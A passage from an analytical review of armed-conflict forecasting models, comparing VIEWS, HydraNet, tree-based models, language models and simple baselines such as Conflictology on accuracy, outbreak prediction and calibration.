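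The entries included random forests that use news topics, Markov models in which countries move between states of conflict, and transformers, the type of neural network behind current language models. Two country-level entries used only a country's own death counts. Their developers acknowledged that the structure of one prevents it from forecasting any change in trend, and that the other cannot forecast the outbreak of a conflict.

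The scoring committee, which included academic forecasters and people with experience in the German Foreign Office and the UN's humanitarian office, recommended adding Conflictology after the contest had begun. The organisers therefore used it as a point of reference and not as an official benchmark. In February 2025, PRIO reported that it ranked first for both countries and map cells. Among countries, a Markov model by David Randahl and Johan Vegelius and a Bayesian model by Patrick Brandt followed closely. Among map cells, the tree-based models of Mittermaier's team came closest.

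The final result for map cells was better for the modellers. Mittermaier and colleagues, citing the 2026 VIEWS leaderboard, report that their models ranked first among all contributions. The modellers could not have adjusted these forecasts afterwards. The ranking doesn't show whether their models also beat Conflictology, which was the organisers' benchmark and not a contribution. The evidence for countries is thinner, since the February standings can have covered at most seven of the twelve months.

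A single year is also a small sample, and a different year could have produced a different leader. Conflictology does well when wars continue at roughly their recent intensity. In 2022, when Russia launched its full-scale invasion of Ukraine, Conflictology scored 124.0 for countries, worse than the 121.0 for a forecast of no deaths anywhere. Still, more than halfway through the contest, none of the developers' models was ahead of a rule that anyone can apply with a spreadsheet, although the developers had dozens of predictors and more than a year to prepare.

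### Where models add something

The strongest evidence for the models comes from tests on past data. The VIEWS team evaluated its 2020 system on map cells in Africa for 2016–2018, with forecasts up to 36 months ahead. *Next-Generation Conflict Forecasting*, the HydraNet paper, uses the same test to compare the new network with VIEWS and the no-change rule. These are the scores for state-based violence.

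| Score | No-change | VIEWS 2020 | HydraNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average precision (higher is better) | 0.13 | 0.272 | 0.304 |
| AUROC (higher is better) | 0.62 | 0.921 | 0.907 |
| Brier score (lower is better) | 0.007 | 0.005 | 0.009 |

On average precision, VIEWS scored twice as high as the no-change rule, and HydraNet scored slightly higher than VIEWS. The gap between HydraNet and VIEWS was wider for fighting between non-state groups, where HydraNet scored 0.134 and VIEWS 0.047, barely above the no-change rule's 0.04. For one-sided violence, the no-change rule scored 0.06, VIEWS 0.138 and HydraNet 0.162. Except for VIEWS on non-state fighting, the models thus distinguished dangerous places from safe ones much better than the no-change rule did.

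Results are less favourable on the Brier score, where HydraNet did worse than the no-change rule. VIEWS scored about the same as a forecast of zero probability for every cell, which would score about 0.005, the base rate. A model can rank places well and still give them poorly calibrated probabilities.

The choice of baseline also helped the models. The no-change rule uses only whether each cell had deaths last month, so it cannot rank the thousands of cells that had none. This by itself limits its AUROC and average precision. Conflictology, which was not part of this test, would distinguish a cell with deaths in one month of the past year from a cell with deaths in eleven. HydraNet might well beat conflictology, but beating the no-change rule is not evidence that it would.

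HydraNet's accuracy also falls as it forecasts further ahead. For state-based violence, its average precision was about 0.6 at the start of the test period and below 0.25 by the end of the 36 months. The overall figure of 0.304 therefore combines good forecasts for the next few months with much weaker ones for the third year. Simon Polichinel von der Maase, who wrote the paper, trained the network 12 times and reported the run closest to the average, which guards against picking a lucky one.

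Mittermaier's team set a harder test, comparing its tree-based models' forecasts for map cells with those of all five simple rules, including both versions of Conflictology. The table gives the CRPS of the team's main model and of the best simple rule for each year.

| Year | Tree-based model | Best simple rule | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 0.130 | 0.144 | 10% |
| 2019 | 0.101 | 0.107 | 5% |
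| 2020 | 0.118 | 0.123 | 4% |
| 2021 | 0.925 | 0.928 | 0.4% |
| 2022 | 1.127 | 1.131 | 0.3% |
| 2023 | 0.215 | 0.223 | 4% |

The model was more accurate than the best simple rule every year. The best rule was not always the same one, and a user could not have picked it in advance. The margins are small, and they almost vanish in 2021 and 2022, when most of the error came from a few catastrophic months that neither the model nor the rules predicted.

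To test whether such margins are meaningful, the team ran a simulation. They generated artificial data with the same share of zeros as the real data, made nearly perfect forecasts for it, and then replaced the forecasts for a growing share of the violent cell-months with forecasts of no deaths. Each additional 10 per cent replaced raised the CRPS by 0.018 under the conditions of 2018 and by 0.027 under those of 2023. By this measure, the model's lead was equivalent to missing about 8 fewer of every 100 violent cell-months in 2018 and about 3 fewer in 2023. The gain is real but modest, and the conversion is rough because the simulated forecasts were otherwise almost perfect.

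The model's gain comes from places with violence. When the team ranked their model and the five rules country by country, the model came fifth of six on CRPS, and the forecast of no deaths came first. About 40 per cent of the 80 countries had no deaths in any of the six years, and in such countries the model scores worse than the forecast of no deaths because it always assigns violence a small probability. When the team kept only country-years with deaths, the model came first, ahead of Conflictology with neighbouring cells.

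The second ranking deserves some caution because it covers only country-years that turned out violent, which nobody could have identified in advance. Selecting them afterwards favours forecasters who tend to predict violence, and even someone who predicted war everywhere would rank well. The yearly scores in the table avoid this problem because they include every cell, peaceful or violent.

The model also had clear failures. For one cell in Cameroon, near the Nigerian border, more than 99 per cent of its 1,000 simulated outcomes had no deaths, but a significant number of people then died there. It was better at predicting where violence would happen than when. Near active fighting, it gave whole clusters of cells a raised risk, but deaths then occurred in only some of those cells.

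A benchmark's score can depend heavily on how it is calculated. The log score, a secondary measure, checks how much probability a forecast gave to the range containing the true death toll, and lower is better. For map cells in 2018, Conflictology scored 0.86 in the calculations of Mittermaier and colleagues but 0.08 in the organisers'. The difference apparently comes from the number of simulated outcomes. The score divides death tolls into 11 ranges and adds one imaginary outcome to each to avoid infinite penalties. This hardly matters for a forecast with 1,000 outcomes, but Conflictology has only 12, so when all of them are zero, the forecast's probability of zero falls from 100 to 57 per cent (13 in 23). The organisers first expand short forecasts to 1,000 outcomes. The tree-based model, at 0.07, is ahead either way, but only slightly on the organisers' figures.

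Some of the most impressive results come from comparisons that leave out simple rules. *Dynamic Attention (DynAttn)* compares its model with VIEWS's published forecasts for August 2024 to July 2025. For countries, the model's root mean squared error averaged about 190 deaths over the 12 months, compared with about 410 for VIEWS. For map cells, the model did better than VIEWS in 10 of the 12 months.

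This does not prove that DynAttn beats a simple rule, for three reasons. First, the test includes neither a no-change baseline nor Conflictology. Second, each forecasting distance is tested on a single month, so one or two countries can decide the result. Third, the test counts deaths from all three of UCDP's types of violence, whereas VIEWS forecasts only state-based deaths. Cartel killings in Mexico therefore count as errors for VIEWS, although Mexico alone explains only a small part of the gap. More elaborate methods can also do much worse than none. Two of the other models in the comparison, DynENet and PatchTST, produced errors so large that some appear as infinite.

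*The geometry of conflict* also uses the VIEWS ensemble as its benchmark, over four half-years in 2022 and 2023, and describes it as the leading benchmark in the field. It may be, but beating VIEWS does not show that a new model also beats Conflictology.

### Seven of the ten deadliest countries

For journalists and officials, VIEWS has a simpler measure of success, which is how many of the year's ten deadliest countries it named correctly. PRIO (2025) cites a "strong predictive track record", with VIEWS naming seven of the ten in 2024 and six in 2023. That is much better than picking ten countries at random from about 190, which would get about 0.5 right on average.

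But random choice is too weak a baseline, because anyone who follows the news can name several of the world's worst wars. A better baseline is the previous year's top ten, unchanged. PRIO gave neither that comparison nor the lists behind its two results, but the course of the wars puts some limits on what the comparison could have shown.

For 2023, a list copied from the ten deadliest places of 2022 could have scored eight at most, because it would have missed Sudan, where large-scale war began in April, and Israel and Gaza, where it began in October. VIEWS scored six, which may have been better or worse than copying. Copying was easier for 2024 because the wars in Ukraine, Gaza, Sudan, Myanmar, Burkina Faso, Somalia and Nigeria were all under way by the end of 2023 and continued through 2024. If those seven were in the top ten in both years, the copied list would have matched VIEWS's score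 of seven. If Syria or Ethiopia was also in both, the copied list would have beaten VIEWS.

A count of hits also gives all ten places equal weight. Correctly forecasting Ukraine counts as much as correctly forecasting the country in tenth place, even though Ukraine was predictable without a model. A count of how many newcomers to the list VIEWS correctly forecast would be more informative, because copying the previous list would miss all of them.

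The VIEWS forecast for 2026 allows a sharper test because it departs clearly from recent death counts in the largest wars. It projected 28,300 battle deaths in Ukraine, where UCDP had recorded 59,600 in the first ten months of 2025, and 7,700 in Israel and Palestine, where the count was roughly 14,000 for the period before and shortly after the October ceasefire. Carrying forward the 2025 monthly average would have given forecasts of about 71,500 and 16,800. UCDP's provisional counts for December 2026, due around 20 January 2027, will complete the year's data and show which forecast was closer.

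## Can the systems foresee wars that have not started?

The largest wars in VIEWS's forecast for 2026 were already under way, so the main question was how many people would die in them. An outbreak in a peaceful country is harder to foresee because there is no recent violence, which is the best predictor. *The Hard Problem of Prediction for Conflict Prevention* (Mueller and Rauh, 2021) is named for this difficulty and measures how much of a model's skill remains when a country has had no battle deaths for ten years.

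### Why recent violence predicts so well

Mueller and Rauh treated a country as in conflict in any month with at least one death from any of UCDP's three types of violence. An onset is the first such month after a quiet one. Their data contain 2,112 onsets, and almost 90 per cent came within two years of the previous fighting. When fighting has just stopped, the chance that it resumes the next month is close to 40 per cent. More than two years after the last death, the chance is about 0.5 per cent a month, and after ten years it is about 0.2 per cent.

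Wars recur partly because of what they leave behind. *The Currents of Conflict* (von der Maase, 2025) reviews research that points to weapons that stay in circulation, veterans who struggle to return to civilian life and people who profited from the fighting and may sabotage a peace. Money and skilled workers also leave the country, which weakens the state and gives young men less to lose by joining a rebellion. Many of these effects cross borders.

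Von der Maase, who also built HydraNet, then forecast violence in African map cells for 2015–2017 from past violence alone. The model's AUROC was 0.93. Only VIEWS's best ensemble, which used hundreds more predictors, did slightly better over the full 36 months, and the simpler model was ahead in the first three. Most of the 0.93 comes from separating places with a history of war from places without one, so it is weak evidence that the model can foresee new wars, though an official could easily read it that way.

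### What is left without it

Mueller and Rauh trained three versions of a random forest. The first used only conflict history, measured as the number of months since the last death, since the last month with at least 50 deaths, and since the last month with at least 500. The second used only news topics, and the third used both. Each month from February 2005 to August 2020, they retrained the models on the data then available and forecast outbreaks for the following month. The table gives the AUROC.

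| Predictors | All cases | No deaths for ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Conflict history | 0.92 | 0.53 |
| News text | 0.84 | 0.79 |
| Both | 0.92 | 0.79 |

In long-peaceful countries, conflict history predicts war hardly better than a coin toss, with a confidence interval of 0.44 to 0.63, where 0.5 is chance. Forecasts based on news text keep most of their accuracy there, and adding conflict history makes no difference. News becomes the better predictor about 30 months after the last conflict death. For forecasts a year ahead, the combined model scored 0.73 on the hard cases.

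The trees in the random forest usually split first on how long ago people last died in fighting, and use news topics mainly lower down. Before an outbreak in a long-peaceful country, newspapers gave almost twice the usual share of their coverage to terrorism, and a smaller share than usual to the economy, trade and transport. When Mueller and Rauh added data on political institutions, child mortality and wars in neighbouring countries, the combined model did not consistently improve.

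An AUROC of 0.79 is well above chance, but outbreaks in these countries are so rare that most warnings would still be false. If 10,000 country-months in long-peaceful countries included 20 outbreaks, a model with this score might catch about 9 of them while raising false alarms in 10 per cent of the other months, though the exact trade-off depends on the shape of its ROC curve. It would then give 9 correct warnings and 998 false ones, so fewer than one warning in 100 would be correct, compared with one in 500 for warnings issued at random.

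Part of the score may also come from predicting where outbreaks happen rather than when. A model can get a good AUROC by always ranking a fragile state above Iceland. Mueller and Rauh report that many of the shifts in news topics also appear when they compare each country only with itself, which suggests that the model captures some of the timing too. One death is enough to count as an onset, so many of these outbreaks are single attacks, not wars. The overall results were similar when the researchers raised the threshold to 50 deaths.

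The case studies include two clear failures. The model gave no warning before August 2020, when UCDP recorded conflict deaths in Belarus. In Lesotho, the estimated risk rose during a political crisis in 2014 that included gunfire and an alleged coup attempt, but UCDP recorded no onset. Tunisia and Cameroon are harder to classify because the risk in both countries rose above the researchers' threshold for intervention long before anyone died. Those early warnings count as false alarms in a test of forecasts for the following month, but they may be the most useful kind for someone trying to prevent a war.

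News may contain more information than topic models can extract. *From Newswire to Nexus* (2025) criticises them for using only the share of coverage on each of 15 to 25 topics, not the text itself. A report that a general has met a rebel leader and a report that the general has threatened one could both count as just military news.

News reports of conflict-related tension also tend to increase before wars between states. *Saving Human Lives* (2014) describes a search for such reports since 1902 in Google's newspaper archive, which has over 60 million pages. Their number typically rose well before a war began, and this gave earlier warning than models based on regime type, relative power and military spending. However, the pattern comes from looking back at wars that did happen, and tensions that fill newspapers and then subside look the same while they last.

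### Why minimising error leads to forecasts near zero

A model trained to minimise squared error in its forecasts of death tolls also has difficulty warning of new wars, because its best forecast for a quiet place is usually close to zero. Suppose a quiet map cell has a 0.2 per cent chance of an outbreak that would kill 100 people, and no deaths otherwise. A forecast of 100 deaths would have an expected squared error of 0.998 × 100², or 9,980, while a forecast of zero would have an expected squared error of 0.002 × 100², or 20. The average, 0.2 deaths, would give the lowest expected error, 19.96.

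A model trained to minimise squared error will forecast about 0.2 for this cell, which nobody would read as a warning. The squared error of that forecast is only 0.2 per cent lower than that of a forecast of zero, so training does little to teach the model what distinguishes this cell from thousands of others. If the model is trained to minimise absolute error, the best forecast is exactly zero unless the chance of an outbreak is more than half.

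ShapeFinder, the model in *The geometry of conflict*, cannot forecast outbreaks outside areas of recent fighting. It groups nearby cells that had deaths in the previous 12 months into active zones, joining cells up to about 100 km apart. It then finds past episodes with a similar shape in space and time and bases its forecast on what followed them. Quiet cells inside an active zone can still receive a positive forecast, but the forecast everywhere else is zero. About 10 per cent of deaths came from outbreaks that the model could not forecast for this reason.

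ShapeFinder's forecasts inside the zones also tend to leave out rare outcomes. It sorts similar past episodes into groups by how they continued and averages the largest group. If two of three similar episodes stayed stable and the third turned into a much bloodier war, it would forecast stability.

More predictors do not solve the problem. VIEWS draws on a large collection of political and economic data, but it also forecast far too few deaths where deaths more than tripled. Zero was still the forecast with the lowest error for cells outside the active zones.

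Thomas Schincariol, who wrote the paper, proposes scoring models by ordinary error in active conflict zones and, elsewhere, by a measure that strongly rewards correctly predicting an onset. This would encourage developers to build models that give more warnings. The warnings would not be more precise unless the models also used better evidence, such as the news text in Mueller and Rauh's work.

### How accuracy fades

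The best-known claim that a model can foresee outbreaks comes from the PITF. In an article published in 2010, Goldstone, Bates and colleagues, in *A Global Model for Forecasting Political Instability*, report over 80 per cent accuracy two years ahead. Their model has only four variables:

- the type of political regime
- infant mortality
- whether at least four neighbouring countries have armed conflicts
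- whether the state discriminates against a minority

Regime type was the strongest predictor of instability. Partial democracies in which polarised blocs compete for total control had odds more than 30 times those of full autocracies.

The 80 per cent figure is the share of cases that the model classified correctly in a sample of 117 onsets and 351 stable cases from the same regions and years. It was right about 80.3 per cent of the onsets and 81.8 per cent of the stable cases. Onsets made up a quarter of that sample but only 1.9 per cent of all country-years. In 1,000 ordinary country-years, the same rates would produce about 15 correct warnings and 179 false ones, so only about 8 per cent of warnings would come true.

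That calculation is approximate, because the stable cases differ from the world as a whole. Matching by region leaves out many easy cases in Europe and North America, which makes the test harder. But the researchers chose only countries that had been stable for at least seven years around the date in question, which makes it easier.

Goldstone and colleagues also ran a more realistic test of how well an analyst in 1994 could have forecast the following decade with this model. They estimated its coefficients from data up to 1994, forecast 1995 for every eligible country, then added the new data and repeated the process for each year up to 2004. But they had chosen the model's four variables using data that ran to 2003, so an analyst in 1994 could not have known to use them.

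Later years provided a better test of the model. Bowlsby, Chenoweth and colleagues (2019) found in *The Future is a Moving Target* that its predictive power varied greatly over time. It peaked in 1995–2004, the same period the original study had used to validate the model, and was relatively poor afterwards. The Arab uprisings, which broke out in autocracies that the model rated as fairly safe, do not fully explain the decline. Models of nonviolent uprisings and of armed conflict had similar problems.

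Bowlsby and colleagues conclude that the causes of instability change over time. Another possible reason is that the chosen variables fit the validation period too closely.

Forecasters seldom publish a list of countries at risk and then check it after the forecast period ends. In *Genocide Forecasting*, Goldsmith and Butcher checked a list from the Atrocity Forecasting Project, to which they both belonged. The list named 15 countries at risk of a new genocide or politicide (mass killing of political opponents) in 2011–2015. The project published it in August 2012, but the model used data only up to 2010.

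The results depend on what counts as genocide. The PITF recorded two onsets, and the list of 15 countries included one, in the Central African Republic, but missed the other, in Iraq. It included four of the nine countries where Genocide Watch recorded extermination and, by the study's main count, four of the twelve that received UN warnings. Choosing 15 of the model's 142 countries at random would have caught about 11 per cent of cases on average, so the list did three to five times better than chance. AUROC ranged from 0.81 to 0.96, but the highest figure is based on only the PITF's two cases.

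Such a list can identify a country at risk before analysts do. The Central African Republic ranked first on the basis of data from before 2011, while the International Crisis Group, which relies on analysts, began to signal serious concern only after a coup in 2013. The list for 2016–2020 missed two major cases. Myanmar, sixth on the earlier list, was not among the 15 on the new one, and in August 2017 its army began a campaign of mass killing and expulsion against the Rohingya. Ethiopia was also missing, and the war in Tigray, in which armed forces massacred civilians, began there in November 2020.

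### Four wars that did start

Large wars broke out or escalated sharply in Ethiopia, Ukraine, Sudan and Israel between 2020 and 2023. None of these countries was a hard case by Mueller and Rauh's definition, because all four had recent conflict deaths. A country model that relies on past violence would have given each of them a raised risk, but it would probably have forecast violence at the same level and in the same places as before.

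The war in Tigray began in 2020, during the forecast window of the first VIEWS contest (October 2020 to March 2021). The Ethiopian government was already fighting insurgents in Oromia, but Tigray had seen little fighting since the border war with Eritrea ended in 2000. So most of Tigray was a hard case for local forecasts, though Ethiopia was not one for country-level forecasts. The no-change baseline necessarily missed the war because it predicts no change, yet it did better in the contest than most entries on common metrics. Those metrics are therefore very weak evidence of whether a model can foresee a war.

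Two of the main public systems could not have forecast Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine. VIEWS did not yet cover Europe, and conflictforecast.org does not try to predict attacks by other states. Simple rules that project recent fighting forward would have predicted more low-level fighting in the Donbas. Russia's troop build-up at the border in 2021 did not appear in UCDP's data because it caused no deaths. The US government, which had intelligence that these models lack, warned of an invasion for months.

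Sudan is the clearest case of forecasters flagging a risk but not its scale. It was second on Goldsmith and Butcher's list for 2016–2020, and there had been fighting in Darfur for two decades. The war that broke out in April 2023 started in the capital, between the army and the Rapid Support Forces, a paramilitary group that had fought on the government's side. A model trained on where people had died before would have pointed mainly to Darfur, and a list of countries cannot show in which month a war will start.

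*The Limits of LLM Forecasting* (Nemkova, 2026) tested several forecasting methods on past data. One was a logistic regression, a simple statistical model, which used 11 figures on recent violence and no country names. It correctly warned of an escalation in Israel in October 2023, but it was predicting only whether deaths would exceed their recent level by more than 30 per cent, and the real increase was far larger. Over 120 country-months for Israel, Iran, Belarus and Poland, the regression gave five correct warnings and 17 false alarms.

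The four cases differ in what went wrong. Ethiopia's absence from the genocide list was a forecasting failure. Two of the systems were not built to forecast a war like the invasion of Ukraine. In Sudan and Israel, an official would hardly have needed a model to know from past violence that fighting might flare up again. None of the forecasts described here pointed to wars as large as those that followed.

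### Do people or language models do better?

Large language models could in principle combine news, history and numerical data, as a human analyst does. Nemkova tested two models released in 2024, Llama-3.3-70B and GPT-4o, on 660 cases from 22 countries, including 132 escalations. The test used the F1 score, which combines precision with recall (the share of escalations that a method catches) as 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall). A perfect forecaster scores 1.

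| Method | F1 |
|---|---|
| Logistic regression on recent violence | 0.402 |
| Llama, country name and dates only | 0.374 |
| GPT-4o, country name and dates only | 0.333 |
| "Yes" every time | 0.333 |
| Llama with counts of earlier events | 0.252 |
| GPT-4o with counts of earlier events | 0.168 |

GPT-4o scored no better than a forecaster who always answered "yes". It answered "no" every month for Israel, Iran, Belarus and Poland, and so missed the escalation of October 2023. Its precision and recall show that it answered "yes" every month for Sudan, Haiti and Mali. Llama answered "yes" in all 210 cases from the seven countries with the least English-language coverage per conflict event, including Myanmar, Somalia and Yemen. Nemkova concludes that these models sort countries into dangerous and safe ones instead of forecasting changes.

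The design of the test explains part of this result. A model given only a country's name and a date has little basis for treating one month differently from the next. In the second version, the models received three monthly counts of events, but these came from before the 30 days that the regression used and did not include deaths. The regression did better partly because it had newer and richer data. Even so, about 70 per cent of its warnings were false.

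*What Drives LLM Self-Reflection?* (Nemkova and Indukuri, 2026) tested the same two models with much more information. It used 310 cases from Sudan, Ethiopia, Somalia, Myanmar and Ukraine between late 2023 and early 2026. Each prompt contained conflict statistics, economic indicators, news topics and the outputs of two machine-learning models, and asked whether deaths in the next 14 days would exceed 130 per cent of their recent level.

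Llama scored an F1 of 0.278 when it had to answer straight away, while GPT-4o scored 0.028 because it almost always answered "no". In the best set-up, Llama first named the kind of uncertainty it faced, such as conflicting sources, and a fixed rule then gave it a matching instruction for a second attempt. This raised its score to 0.379. When the researchers picked the kind of uncertainty at random, the score was 0.338, so much of the gain came from varying the instruction, whether or not it matched the uncertainty.

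Escalations made up 21 per cent of the cases, so a forecaster who always answered "yes" would have scored about 0.35, which is within the best set-up's confidence interval of 0.322 to 0.436. The best set-up caught 68 per cent of escalations, but only about one in four of its warnings was correct. Nemkova and Indukuri compared the versions of the language models only with each other, not with the two machine-learning models whose outputs were in the prompts, so the experiment cannot show whether the language models improved on those forecasts. In 12 other countries, the best set-up scored 0.280, against 0.260 for a straight answer.

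Both studies tested models from 2024 and left out the reasoning models that followed, so they are weak evidence about what current models can do.

A less accurate forecaster can still be useful alongside a better one. *When Do Language Models Add Value?* (Tiwari, Bandaru and Ji, 2026) tested four openly available language models on 4,974 questions from prediction markets, forecasting crowds and data series, including ACLED's. Most of the questions were not about conflict. The models gave probabilities without searching for information. The best model's Brier score was 25 per cent worse than that of the existing forecasts from markets, crowds or statistical models, but combining the language models with those forecasts still improved the score by about 3 per cent.

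An invented example shows how this can happen. A crowd gives each of ten countries a 10 per cent chance of conflict, and conflict breaks out in two of them. A language model gives 80 per cent to five countries, including those two, and 10 per cent to the rest. The crowd's Brier score is 0.17 and the model's is 0.205, and lower scores are better. But if an analyst moves the crowd's forecasts about 43 per cent of the way towards the model's, the five countries get 40 per cent each and the score falls to 0.125. The score improves because the model, though too confident, gave a higher chance than the crowd did to both countries where conflict broke out.

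The models help more when they forecast independently. When Tiwari and colleagues showed them the existing forecast first, the gain from combining the two fell by about half. The models also contributed more when a market or crowd had few participants. That might make them useful for neglected conflicts, which attract few forecasters, but Nemkova found that Llama answered "yes" every time for such conflicts.

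In 2024, language models did substantially worse than expert human forecasters on ForecastBench questions whose answers nobody yet knew, as *When AI Navigates the Fog of War* (2026) recounts. Such questions matter because a newer model's training data probably covers the invasion of Ukraine and the attack of October 2023, and telling the model to ignore that knowledge does not reliably work. Tiwari and colleagues therefore used only questions dated at least 31 days after a model's training data ended, though they acknowledge that even this cannot exclude every leak. A fair test of today's models on new wars needs wars that begin after their training, and only a few begin each year.

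## Do the stated probabilities and death tolls match what happens?

AUROC measures how well a model ranks dangerous countries above safe ones, but not whether countries with a stated risk of 30 per cent go to war about three times in ten. An agency needs to know that before it spends money on the risk. A forecast is well calibrated when its stated probabilities match how often the events happen. *The 2023/24 VIEWS Prediction Challenge* gives the example of a model that assigns ten cases a 30 per cent chance of at least 100 deaths. If the model is well calibrated, about three of the ten will reach 100.

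### Checking a probability

To check calibration, an evaluator groups forecasts by stated probability and compares each group's forecasts with how often conflict began. This invented reliability table does so for a model that forecast the risk of a new conflict in each of 1,000 country-years.

| Stated risk | Country-years | Onsets expected | Onsets that occurred | Actual rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
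| 2% | 800 | 16 | 4 | 0.5% |
| 20% | 150 | 30 | 15 | 10% |
| 60% | 50 | 30 | 15 | 30% |

The model ranks countries well, with an AUROC of 0.88, but its probabilities are too high. It forecast 76 onsets and only 34 occurred. AUROC does not measure this error because it depends only on the order of the forecasts, so it would still be 0.88 if every stated risk were ten times smaller.

The Brier score does register it. The model scores 0.0342, slightly worse than the 0.0328 that anyone could get by giving every country the average risk of 3.4 per cent. If the model stated the actual rates instead, its score would improve to 0.0280. For forecasts grouped in this way, the score splits into three parts:

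Brier = Σ nₖ(pₖ − fₖ)²/N − Σ nₖ(fₖ − f)²/N + f(1 − f)

Here nₖ is the number of forecasts in group k, pₖ is their stated risk, fₖ is their actual rate, f is the overall rate and N is the total number of forecasts. The sum with (pₖ − fₖ)² measures miscalibration and is 0.0062. The sum with (fₖ − f)² measures how well the model separates risky cases from safe ones and is 0.0049. Exaggerated risks therefore worsen the model's Brier score by more than its ability to tell countries apart improves it. HydraNet, which ranked map cells well but had a poor Brier score, probably has a similar problem.

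Forecasters can correct such errors if they have enough past cases. One team in the VIEWS challenge used Platt scaling, which fits an S-shaped curve to convert a model's raw scores into probabilities in line with observed frequencies. Randahl, Williams and Hegre (2024), in *Bin-Conditional Conformal Prediction of Fatalities from Armed Conflict*, write that probabilities of crossing a death threshold, like those of VIEWS's 2020 system, are "not necessarily well-calibrated".

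Good calibration is not enough to make a forecast useful. One of the challenge's benchmarks draws from 20 years of records for the whole world, so it gives Norway and Sudan almost the same forecast. The organisers expect this benchmark to be well calibrated for the world as a whole and very poor for any single country. A useful forecast is also sharp, meaning it concentrates its probability on a narrow range. Of two equally well-calibrated models, one that puts an 80 per cent chance on 20 to 50 deaths is more useful than one that puts the same chance on 10 to 100.

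### Why one death toll misleads

Two countries can have the same expected toll and need different responses, like the two districts whose hurdle forecasts were both 2 deaths. Suppose a quiet country has a 1 per cent chance of 120 deaths next month and otherwise none, while a country with a low-level insurgency has a 60 per cent chance of 2 deaths and otherwise none. The expected toll is 1.2 in both. The figures come from the challenge's organisers, whose paper misprints the second country's toll as 1, which would make its mean 0.6.

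Training on logarithms, as VIEWS does, makes the comparison worse. A model that minimises squared error in ln(deaths + 1) learns to predict the average logarithm. For the quiet country that is 0.01 × ln 121, or 0.048, which converts back to 0.05 deaths. For the simmering country it is 0.6 × ln 3, or 0.66, which converts back to 0.93 deaths. Even with both risks estimated exactly, the quiet country would look about 19 times safer, despite its risk of disaster. VIEWS later corrects forecasts that are too low, but the correction keeps their order, so the quiet country would still rank below the simmering one.

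Giving the most likely death toll instead of the mean does not help, because the most likely toll for a quiet country is zero. Randahl and colleagues warn that a best guess of zero can hide an alarming chance of more than 1,000 deaths. In the tree-based model of Mittermaier and colleagues, the most likely toll is above zero only in the most violent map cells, so a user who saw only that figure would learn nothing about risk anywhere else.

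### Do the ranges hold?

Forecasters can publish a range instead, such as a 90 per cent chance of 0 to 50 deaths. Such ranges are well calibrated if about 90 per cent of outcomes fall inside them. Statisticians call the share of outcomes that fall inside "coverage".

High coverage is easy to achieve because most recorded death tolls are zero. A range of "zero to zero" for every country would contain the actual toll about 87 per cent of the time, but it would miss every case in which anyone died. For map cells, the same range would have coverage above 99 per cent.

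This also distorts conformal prediction, a standard way to build ranges. The forecaster measures the error on past cases kept out of the model's training and finds the limit that 90 per cent of the errors stay within. The range for a new forecast extends that far on either side.

Suppose the forecaster sets aside 1,000 country-months. Nobody died in 870 of them, and the errors for those months are all below 10 deaths. People died in the other 130, and only 30 of those errors are below 10. The limit is then about 10 deaths, and the ranges cover exactly 90 per cent of all the months, including every month without deaths but only 23 per cent of the months with deaths.

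Randahl and colleagues instead sort the errors into bins by how many people actually died, for example none, 1 to 100 and more than 100, and find a separate limit for each bin. The range includes every possible toll whose distance from the forecast is within the limit for its bin. In tests on simulated data and on VIEWS forecasts, this method consistently reached the intended coverage in each bin, while the standard method's ranges included the actual toll too often in some bins and too rarely in others.

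The improved ranges are somewhat wider and can have gaps, such as "0 to 3 or 400 to 2,000", which are hard to explain to an official. The method's guarantee also assumes that future errors will resemble past ones, an assumption that fails in a new kind of war. *Conflict Forecasting via Conformal Prediction for Markov Processes* (2026) uses curves that compare how often the ranges should contain the actual outcome with how often they do, much as a reliability table does for probabilities.

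The VIEWS challenge scored each entry's 90 per cent range with the interval score, where lower is better. The score is the width of the range plus, if the outcome falls outside it, 20 times the outcome's distance from the nearest end of the range. A range of 0 to 50 deaths scores 50 if five people die and 1,050 if 100 die. The average scores for countries in 2018–2023 are from *Forecasting Densities of Fatalities from State-based Conflicts using Observed Markov Models*.

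| Forecast | Interval score |
|---|---|
| conflictforecast.org team | 770 |
| ShapeFinder | 807 |
| Randahl and Vegelius's main Markov model | 868 |
| Conflictology | 874 |
| No deaths anywhere | 1,137 |
| Last month's toll continues | 3,137 |

The interval score combines the width of the forecast ranges with a penalty for outcomes that fall outside them, so it cannot show how often outcomes fell inside. The best entry's 770 could come from ranges that averaged 770 deaths wide and never missed, from zero-width ranges that missed by an average of 38 deaths, or from anything in between. Randahl and Vegelius describe their model as well calibrated, but they evaluate it with three scores, none of which measures calibration alone. On the interval score, the model beat Conflictology by less than 1 per cent.

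Ranges based on the recent past also work much better in some years than in others. In 2019, Conflictology's interval score was 81 per cent better than that of a forecast of no deaths, but it was only 11 per cent better in 2022 and 3 per cent better in 2023, when large wars had started or stopped.

ACLED builds the ranges for CAST from the model's past errors. When those errors do not give a usable limit on one side, it uses the median error on that side, and when there are no errors on that side, it makes the range symmetric. It then smooths the widths across the six forecast periods. These adjustments are reasonable, but they make it less certain that the ranges contain the actual death toll as often as stated, so users need a comparison of the ranges with outcomes. Few such comparisons have been published for CAST or for the probabilities on conflictforecast.org. The team behind that site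 did well in the challenge with a model of death tolls, but that does not show that the site's probabilities are well calibrated.

### The forecasts for 2026

Our World in Data, a research site that republishes UCDP's figures, has preliminary counts of state-based deaths for January to June 2026, which can be compared with VIEWS's forecasts for the year. PRIO described those forecasts as conservative. If a forecast is on track, about half the deaths it predicted for the year should have occurred by the end of June.

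| Place | VIEWS forecast for all of 2026 | UCDP count, January–June |
|---|---|---|
| Israel and Palestine | 7,700 | Fewer than 800 |
| Pakistan | 2,000 | At least 1,552 |
| Nigeria | 1,900 | 1,556 |
| Yemen | 1,300 | 177 |
| Lebanon | Outside the top ten, so at most about 1,200 | 4,365 |
| Democratic Republic of Congo | Outside the top ten, so at most about 1,200 | 545 |

The figure for Israel and Palestine is an upper limit, calculated by subtracting the deaths in Lebanon from UCDP's regional total. The figure for Pakistan excludes civilian deaths.

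The forecasts were too low in some places and too high in others. If the second half of the year matches the first, deaths will exceed the forecast by more than half in Nigeria and Pakistan, but will be only about a quarter of the forecast in Yemen and about a fifth in Israel and Palestine. The worst error is for Lebanon, where deaths in six months were more than three times the most VIEWS could have forecast for the whole year. VIEWS left the Democratic Republic of Congo out of its top ten, which looks right so far.

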